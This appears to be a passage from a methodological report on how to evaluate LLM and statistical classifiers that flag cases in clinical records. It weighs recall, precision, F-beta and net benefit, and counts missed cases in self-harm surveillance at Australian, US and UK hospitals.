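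A precision check can miss a large bias, as an example from economics shows. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used an LLM to label 35,618 job postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The LLM wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote postings, so a check of its flags would have been reassuring. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that it found. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and longer postings were for better-paid jobs. The uncorrected labels gave a pay gap of about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction. Removing the misses eliminated the bias, while removing the false positives had no effect on it.

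Farahat's label was the exposure in the analysis, not the outcome as in the example above. The same thing could happen with clinical exposures, because very ill patients have long records, and an LLM that overlooks a brief mention in a long record would miss the exposure most often in the patients with the worst outcomes. Farahat finds that for a rare exposure, false positives cause most of the bias if the errors are random. Misses become the larger problem once the missed records differ from the others in outcome by about half the size of the effect. Researchers have to read some unflagged records as well as some flagged ones to find out which kind of error causes more bias in their data.

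Researchers who can review some records by hand don't have to choose between recall and specificity. In the example with 20,000 patients, they could use the classifier with 95% recall and review all 876 flagged records, which is less than 5% of the work of reading every record. If the reviewers make no mistakes, 190 events remain in the treated group and 95 in the untreated group, giving a risk ratio of 2.0 and a difference of 95 events.

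Measuring how common a condition is requires a different balance. *Identifying cases of chronic pain using health administrative data* gives recall and specificity more weight than precision because it aims to measure the burden of disease in a population. A surveillance total is correct only when the number of missed cases equals the number of false positives.

### Stating the exchange rate

A team that knows how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case doesn't need a general rule about whether to put recall or precision first. Suppose the hospital in the running example loosens its classifier, raising recall from 95% to 99% and lowering specificity from 97% to 90%.

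| | Original setting | Looser setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 190 | 198 | +8 |
| False alarms | 294 | 980 | +686 |
| Precision | 39% | 17% | −22 points |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | −0.27 |

Each extra case found brings about 86 extra false alarms. At the earlier figure of 2.5 minutes per note, reading the 694 additional flagged notes would take 29 hours, or 3.6 hours per extra case. That time is well spent if it finds a patient whose cancer has returned without anyone acting on it, but hard to justify if it only adds a patient to a list of people with high blood pressure.

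F1 drops by almost half at the looser setting, but this is not strong evidence against that setting, because F1 does not account for how each kind of error affects the hospital. Extra flags raise F1 only if the share of them that are cases is more than half the current F1. In the example, more than 28% of the extra flags must be cases, which allows at most 2.6 false alarms per extra case. This limit comes from the arithmetic of F1 and becomes stricter as the classifier improves.

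F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

In the Fβ score, a missed case counts β² times as much as a false alarm, and β = 1 gives F1. With β = 2, a common choice when recall matters more, a miss counts four times as much, but the score still falls from 0.74 at the original setting to 0.50 at the looser one. The looser setting scores as well as the original only when β reaches about 9, where a miss counts about 80 times as much as a false alarm.

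The choice of β can also change which classifier looks best. Katz (2026), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, calls recall a crucial safety measure, because a missed reaction can leave a patient on a harmful drug, but uses F1 to balance it against precision. The model with the highest F1 averaged 74% recall and 72% precision, while another averaged 76% recall and 64% precision. The F-scores calculated from these averages are nearly tied at β = 2, and the second model's is higher at β = 3. Neither model is clearly better, because the confidence intervals overlap so much, but there is no reason to use F1 to choose between them when safety comes first.

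*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) advises against both F1 and F-beta because they ignore true negatives, are hard to interpret and change if the labels are swapped. In the running example, F1 is 0.56 for finding cases and 0.98 for finding non-cases, for the same classifier and the same errors. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should give the best expected score to a model that estimates the correct probabilities, and it should either measure only statistical performance or take proper account of the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both, a finding repeated in the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). The first criterion matters less for an LLM that answers only "yes" or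 "no", but the second applies in full.

They recommend a measure such as net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, derived from a patient's own choice. It starts from the threshold probability t, the lowest chance of disease at which the patient would want treatment. Someone who would accept treatment at a 10% chance is willing to have nine people treated unnecessarily for each one who needs it. The formula turns that preference into a weight for false positives:

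net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients or records. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives correspond to income, false positives to spending, and t/(1 − t) to the exchange rate.

In chart review, t is the lowest chance of containing a case that a note can have and still be worth reading. The table gives net benefit in cases per 10,000 notes.

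| False alarms accepted per case found | t | Original setting | Looser setting | Reading every note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 157 | 89 | −889 |
| 49 | 2% | 184 | 178 | 0 |
| 99 | 1% | 187 | 188 | 101 |

A hospital that accepts nine false alarms per case should value the original setting as highly as a search that found 157 cases and raised no false alarms. The looser setting becomes the better choice once the hospital accepts about 86 false alarms per case. Reading every note is better than the looser setting only if the hospital is willing to read about 4,400 non-cases to find one more case.

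Few hospitals could state their exchange rate exactly, and clinicians disagree about it. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, to help decide between extensive and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary extensive operations per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5. But a rough range is often enough. In the running example, the hospital needs to know only whether its limit is above or below 86. That limit could reasonably be much higher than in surgery, because a false alarm in chart review leads to minutes of extra reading instead of an unnecessary operation.

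Vickers and colleagues point out that using a model to make decisions requires a threshold. A hospital that declines to discuss the relative harms of missed cases and false positives still has to choose a threshold for its classifier, and that choice implies how many false positives it will accept to find one more true case.

The same reasoning counts against fixed targets such as "recall of at least 90%". Van Calster and colleagues accept that such a target sounds reasonable but find no basis for it in decision theory, because the number of false alarms per case found depends on specificity and prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the original classifier achieves 95% recall with about 1.5 false alarms per case found. At 0.2% prevalence, the same recall comes with about 16, which a hospital might reject even if it would accept 1.5.

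Wrong labels also distort the number of false alarms per additional case found. Suppose the hospital compares the two settings using the imperfect abstractor from earlier, who finds 90% of cases and wrongly marks 1% of non-cases as cases. The looser setting then appears to find 14 more cases instead of 8, because the abstractor wrongly labels about 7 of the newly flagged non-cases as cases. The hospital would calculate 48 false alarms per additional case instead of 86. If its limit were 60, it would loosen the classifier when it shouldn't.

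Because users weigh missed cases against false positives differently, Chubak and colleagues recommend publishing every algorithm a team has tested, including those with poor accuracy. An algorithm that one team rejects for low precision could suit another that reviews every flag.

### When most flags are false

Very low precision does harm that the net benefit calculation doesn't measure. The calculation gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, and it assumes that reviewers read every flagged note and recognize every case.

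Reviewers may not have time to read every flagged note. If the hospital can read only 500 notes, it can read all 484 flagged at the original setting and find 190 cases. The looser setting would flag 1,178 notes, and reading 500 of them at random would find about 84 cases. Reading the highest-scoring notes first would help if the classifier gives scores.

Reviewers may also become less careful when nearly everything they open is a false alarm. Suppose they recognize 95% of the flagged cases at the original setting, which gives about 181 confirmed cases. At the looser setting, they would have to recognize at least 91% of the 198 flagged cases to match that number, so a drop of four percentage points in the share they recognize would cancel the gain in recall.

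Moura Junior and colleagues argue that urgent-message screening needs enough specificity to prevent alert fatigue, and Katz warns that false alerts could overwhelm clinicians. Neither study measured whether reviewers miss more cases as precision falls. Katz's warning is plausible because precision drops when adverse drug events are rarer. A third of the notes in Katz's study described such an event because the team had selected notes likely to contain one. If the model with 76% recall kept the same recall and specificity in notes where only 2% described an event, its precision would fall from 64% to about 7%.

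At Stanford, more than nine in ten flags were false alarms, and Miranti and colleagues did not test how reliably staff recognize infections in a list with so many false alarms. A hospital could test this by mixing known cases into the list, as can be done when searching unflagged notes.

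## Counting missed cases in disease and injury surveillance

Public health agencies run surveillance systems to follow how often a disease or injury occurs and in whom. A surveillance classifier may read every emergency visit in a region for years, so even a low miss rate can leave out many patients. At 2% prevalence, a classifier with 99% recall misses 200 of the 20,000 cases in a million records. A classifier with 80% recall that reads only 2,000 such records misses 8 of 40. The formula is

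missed cases = records × prevalence × (1 − recall)

The number of missed cases, which can't be calculated from 99% recall alone, shows how much harm remains. If every case should lead to a follow-up call, 200 patients at the larger site won't get one, and a service that wants to reach them needs staff for 200 more calls.

But counts of missed cases can't be used to rank classifiers that ran on different records, because the counts grow with the number of records and with prevalence. The classifier with 99% recall missed 25 times as many cases as the other one, but the other one would have missed 4,000 if it had run on the same million records. When two classifiers run on the same records, the count and the recall always give the same ranking.

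The count also doesn't show how much work it would take to find the missed cases. Missed cases make up about one record in 5,000 at the larger site and one in 250 at the smaller. At 2.5 minutes per note, a reviewer reading at random would need about 208 hours to find one at the larger site and 10 hours at the smaller. Evaluators should therefore report the count with the number of cases, the number of records and the period, for example "8 of 40 cases missed in 2,000 notes from 2025".

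### Self-harm at two Australian hospitals

*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads triage notes, the few lines a nurse writes when a patient arrives at an emergency department. Orygen, a youth mental health organization in Melbourne, uses the system to help monitor self-harm across the state of Victoria.

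Trained researchers and suicide prevention experts at Orygen labeled every note as self-harm, suicidal thoughts or neither, without seeing the other fields in the record. Only a current episode counted, so a note that mentioned only past self-harm was negative. Labeling took several years and up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes, including audits.

In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.91 between two annotators for self-harm. If the notes they both read had the usual prevalence of about 1.4%, each annotator marked about 91% of the cases that the other marked, which is very good agreement on such a rare event. However, these notes were a sample from the Royal Melbourne Hospital, so the kappa doesn't show how consistent the labels were elsewhere.

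The system corrects spelling and expands abbreviations, then a statistical model scores each note using 1,931 words and short phrases. The team trained it on Royal Melbourne notes from 2012 to 2017. They then ran it with the same threshold on later notes from that hospital and on notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 km from Melbourne. The counts below are estimates based on the published recall, precision and prevalence.

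| | Royal Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Latrobe, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 329,655 | 316,877 |
| Prevalence (ten-year average) | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Cases | about 4,600 | about 5,400 |
| Recall | 76% | 73% |
| Precision | 77% | 71% |
| Missed cases | about 1,100 | about 1,450 |
| False alarms | about 1,050 | about 1,600 |
| Notes flagged | about 4,550 | about 5,550 |

The Royal Melbourne figure may be a little low. Chen and colleagues found a prevalence of 1.52% there in 2018–2022, which would raise the estimate to about 1,200 missed cases. Latrobe's total is higher, but it covers ten years instead of four. Per year, the system would have missed about 275 cases at the Royal Melbourne and 145 at Latrobe, even though its recall was lower at Latrobe. These figures count visits, and one person may account for several.

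At both hospitals, the number of false alarms is close to the number of missed cases, so the number of flagged notes is close to the true number of cases. It is about 1% too low at the Royal Melbourne and 3% too high at Latrobe. The ratio of flagged notes to true cases equals recall divided by precision, so the count is about right whenever recall and precision are equal.

Rozova and colleagues wanted to balance recall and precision. They built the system both to flag individual patients and to estimate the number of self-harm cases in the population. For the estimate, they argue that this balance is enough because the overall trend matters more than each individual case. For clinical use, they call near-perfect performance essential. A false alarm about one patient doesn't make up for missing another, and the system is far from near-perfect, since it would have left about one in four self-harm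 presentations at the Royal Melbourne unflagged.

Even when false alarms offset missed cases in the total, the flagged count can still understate a trend. If self-harm cases at the Royal Melbourne rose by 20% while recall and specificity stayed the same, the system would flag only 76% of the additional cases and the number of false alarms would hardly change, so the flagged total would rise by about 15%.

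A change in recall can also be mistaken for a change in self-harm. Latrobe had about 135 cases per quarter. If recall fell from 73% to 60% and nothing else changed, including the number of patients who harmed themselves, the flagged total would drop by about 13%.

The published examples of missed cases suggest that some would be much harder to recover than others. One note describing a cut to the wrist scored 0.3215, just below the threshold of 0.3225. Another, in which the patient reported having taken "a lot of pain killers", scored 0.0002. A third, in which the nurse had misspelled "polypharmacy" and "agitated", scored 0.0012.

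Rozova and colleagues suggest that users could review notes just below the threshold, and report that fewer than 3% of notes score above 0.1. At the Royal Melbourne, that would be fewer than 10,000 notes over four years, which would take about 200 hours to read at the annotators' pace. This review would find the patient with the cut wrist but neither of the other two. Someone would have to read the remaining 320,000 notes to be sure of finding those two, which would take about 6,400 hours.

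### A newer system at three hospitals

Chen and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, built a newer system around an LLM. The LLM screens every note, then extracts evidence of self-harm from the notes that pass, and a statistical model makes the final decision. The team trained the statistical model only on Royal Melbourne notes and tested the system at three hospitals. The case counts below are exact, and the error counts are calculated from the published recall and precision.

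| | Royal Melbourne, 2018–2022 | Latrobe, 2018–2022 | Sunshine, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 369,148 | 163,975 | 243,628 |
| Cases | 5,593 | 2,676 | 2,576 |
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Precision | 85.3% | 80.1% | 71.0% |
| Missed cases | about 1,120 | about 440 | about 400 |
| False alarms | about 770 | about 560 | about 890 |
| Flagged total | 6% too low | 4% too high | 19% too high |

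Sunshine Hospital, in Melbourne's western suburbs, has the highest recall and the fewest missed cases, but its total case count is the least accurate. An inaccurate total can mislead officials who compare hospitals. Self-harm was 43% more common among visits to the Royal Melbourne than among visits to Sunshine according to the annotators' labels (1.52% against 1.06%), but only 13% more common according to the system's flags.

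Training the final model on Sunshine's own notes lowered its recall at Sunshine to 77.1% and raised its precision to 80.5%. The total would be 4% too low instead of 19% too high, but the model would miss about 590 cases instead of 400. An agency that wants a total would choose the locally trained model, but a hospital that wants to offer care to each patient might prefer the other model if it can review the extra false alarms.

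### Cases that diagnosis codes miss

Many surveillance systems rely on diagnosis codes, so the number of cases they miss is a useful baseline. Rozova and colleagues cite a review in which codes had an average recall of 35.5% for intentional self-injury. At that rate, codes would have missed about 3,000 of the Royal Melbourne's 4,600 cases, compared with about 1,100 for the system.

A coded total can be too high even when the codes miss most cases. *Impact of Alcohol Intoxication on Mortality and Emergency Department Resource Use*, a study of 16 emergency departments in Alberta, used codes to select patients. The codes had a recall of 40.0% and a specificity of 98.2% for self-harm, and they included accidental poisoning and events of undetermined intent. In a department where 1.4% of visits involve self-harm, those rates would give 560 correctly coded cases, 840 missed cases and about 1,770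 false positives per 100,000 visits, so the coded total would be two-thirds too high. The actual number of false positives could be quite different, because specificity depends on which patients the validation included.

Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records*, estimated how many US veterans had self-harm recorded in their notes but not in their codes. Of 1,329,120 veterans, 24,625 had a self-harm code. A statistical model estimated the probability of self-harm for each of the others from age, other diagnoses, procedures and clinical observations. Four reviewers then searched the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, whose probabilities ranged from 1% to 97%. They found self-harm in 39 charts, fewer than the 48 the model had predicted.

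After lowering the model's probabilities to match, the team estimated that about 80,600 veterans had documented self-harm but no code for it. Codes captured about 23% of veterans with documented self-harm (95% confidence interval 18% to 32%). That interval corresponds to about 53,000 to 114,000 missed veterans, and even the lower figure is more than twice the number with a code.

This recall covers any self-harm in nearly 20 years of records, including attempts before a veteran enrolled, so it isn't comparable with recall for single emergency visits. The Veterans Health Administration also records suicidal behavior on separate standard forms, so a missing code doesn't mean nobody followed up.

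At a British emergency department, Chris Humphries and colleagues compared codes with human labels for visits involving alcohol, drugs or self-harm. The Usher Institute's *Clinical Language Informatics* page, which lists their 2026 paper, describes the labels as adjudicated by clinicians. Yesil Science's *Hospital coding misses half of addiction cases* (2026) summarizes the results for 2,256 patients:

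| Source | Share of visits involving alcohol, drugs or self-harm |
|---|---|
| Reference labels | 12.1% |
| Diagnosis codes | 6.0% |
| Clinicians reviewing the records | 10.0% |
| LLM | 15.6% |

The department has 105,096 visits a year. If these shares hold for all of them, codes miss at least 6,400 relevant visits a year, or about 18 a day. The true number is higher if some of the coded visits were coded wrongly. The LLM's total, by contrast, is about 29% too high.

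Yesil Science also reports that codes miss 12,890 "domain involvements" a year. A visit that involves both alcohol and self-harm counts as two. The reference labels averaged 1.32 involvements per relevant patient and the codes 1.07, which works out to about 16,800 and 6,700 involvements a year. The difference is only about 10,000, but it equals the number missed only if none of the coded involvements were wrong. The published figure could be larger because some were wrong, or because it includes some of the LLM's false alarms.

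For self-harm, the LLM had a balanced accuracy of 98.2%, compared with 90.8% for the clinicians. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so 98.2% could mean a recall of 96.4% with no false alarms, or perfect recall with false alarms on 3.6% of the visits that didn't involve self-harm. The number of missed cases therefore can't be calculated from balanced accuracy alone.

### Small numbers

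Recall is unstable when there are few cases. At the small site from the start of this section, each additional miss lowers recall by 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 64% to 91% with 32 of 40 cases found, and about 98.9% to 99.1% with 19,800 of 20,000 found.

The same problem arises when evaluators divide a large dataset into short periods or small groups. With 135 cases per quarter at Latrobe, chance alone could move measured recall between about 65% and 80%. One bad quarter is therefore weak evidence that the system has become worse, but a fall lasting several quarters is much stronger.

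Recall is even harder to estimate for rare kinds of self-harm. Chen and colleagues had a clinical psychologist record the method of self-harm in 1,016 notes, and one of the more dangerous methods appeared in only 14. If a system missed 3 of those 14, its recall would be 79%, with a confidence interval from 49% to 95%. With so few cases, "3 of 14 missed" is more informative than the percentage, and someone can read all three notes to find out why the system missed them.

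### Clustered misses

An overall count doesn't show whether the missed cases are spread evenly across groups. Suppose a tenth of the Royal Melbourne's 4,600 cases belong to a group with 40% recall, and recall is 80% for everyone else. Overall recall is still 76%, but that group accounts for a quarter of the missed cases (276 of 1,104).

Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, looked for such groups among 3,828 mental health emergency visits by children aged 6 to 17 in Southern California. Two annotators read the records, and child psychiatrists settled their disagreements. This review found that 1,760 visits involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Only 1,282 visits had a code for either, so codes missed at least 478, or 27%.

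The team then trained models on different parts of the record and scored each by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model that used only codes and the stated reason for the visit scored 0.88 for adolescents and 0.82 for younger children, 0.90 for girls and 0.82 for boys, and only about 0.70 for children with disruptive behavior disorders. Adding the rest of the coded record and an LLM's reading of the notes raised the score to at least 0.90 in all 20 demographic groups and 12 of 15 diagnostic groups.

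These scores suggest that a count based on codes would understate the problem most among younger children and boys, though they don't give the number of missed children in each group, which depends on the threshold. An agency using such a count might direct less prevention work to these groups.

Misses can also cluster by severity. *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation study in which codes found 56% of emergency patients with opioid misuse. They found 65% of those who went home but 31% of those admitted to the hospital, which implies that admitted patients were about a quarter of the cases but about 40% of the missed ones. False positives elsewhere might offset the missed cases in the total count, but they would do further harm to individuals. Zitu and colleagues cite a study in which 40.7% of primary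 care clinics would not accept a new patient already on long-term opioids, and they worry that wrong labels could create similar barriers.

In the Australian data, missed cases cluster by place and time. Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* that staff at two hospitals described self-harm in different words, and that these differences were associated with weaker performance across sites. The regional hospital's notes were about twice as long as the Royal Melbourne's, and terms for medication and alcohol played a larger part in them.

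Recall at the Royal Melbourne dipped around the first half of 2020, when the Covid pandemic reached Australia, and then stabilized. At Latrobe it began to fall in the second half of 2020 and kept falling. An unadjusted count of self-harm would have been too low at a time when officials would particularly have wanted to know whether it was rising. A yearly audit at each hospital could detect such a change in recall, but it would have to include unflagged notes and would face the sampling limits described earlier.

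Missed cases that are concentrated in one group of patients can also affect later research. *Patterns in health service use*, a study of patients' care in the year after self-harm, drew its patients from Royal Melbourne data compiled using automated text processing and periodic manual audits. The audits probably recover some of the missed cases. If the remaining ones are mostly patients who say little at triage, the results will describe the care of patients who disclose more.

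### Missed cases created or hidden by labels

As in the running example, some apparent misses may come from wrong positive labels. The Royal Melbourne data include about 325,000 non-cases. If annotators had wrongly marked 0.1% of them as self-harm, nearly 325 of the system's 1,100 apparent misses would not be misses. A kappa of 0.91 is consistent with a single annotator making that many mistakes, although a second reading would catch many of them.

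The note with the misspelled "polypharmacy" may be an example. It is labeled self-harm, but the published version doesn't mention intent, though the system has removed the numbers from it. Another annotator might reasonably have labeled it negative.

Wrong negative labels hide cases that the system also missed. Another 100 such cases would bring the true number of misses to about 1,200 and lower recall from 76% to about 74%. Cases are also missed when notes are left blank. The Royal Melbourne had 6,072 blank notes in ten years, and at the usual prevalence about 85 of those patients would have harmed themselves.

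Correcting wrong negative labels only among the notes a system flagged can raise recall, but it doesn't find any missed cases. Chen and colleagues reviewed some of Sunshine's apparent false alarms and found overdoses that had been labeled negative despite documented suicidal intent. If 100 of the 890 false alarms were really cases, recall would rise from 84.6% to 85.2%, but the number of missed cases would stay at about 400.

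Labels for current self-harm depend on timing, which annotators find harder to judge than whether self-harm occurred. In the Oxford psychiatric notes described earlier, Kormilitzin and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.86 for the presence of self-harm and 0.71 for whether it was recent. The Australian annotators also had to judge timing. If a patient was discharged after self-harm and returned the same day feeling unwell, their rules required them to label the second visit negative. Flagging that visit therefore counts as a false alarm, though a clinician might still want to know about the patient.

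A few chart labels can change the veterans' estimate by thousands. At least one of the four reviewers missed the evidence of self-harm in 11 of the 39 positive charts, and together they missed it in 17 of their 156 readings of those charts. They also disagreed about what counted as self-harm. One reviewer initially counted 45 positive charts, including many in which a veteran had punched a wall or door without stating an intent to self-harm. Judging by the gap between the model's original and adjusted estimates, each additional positive chart among the 97 would add roughly 3,750 veterans to the number that codes missed, so using 45 instead of 39 would add more than 20,000.
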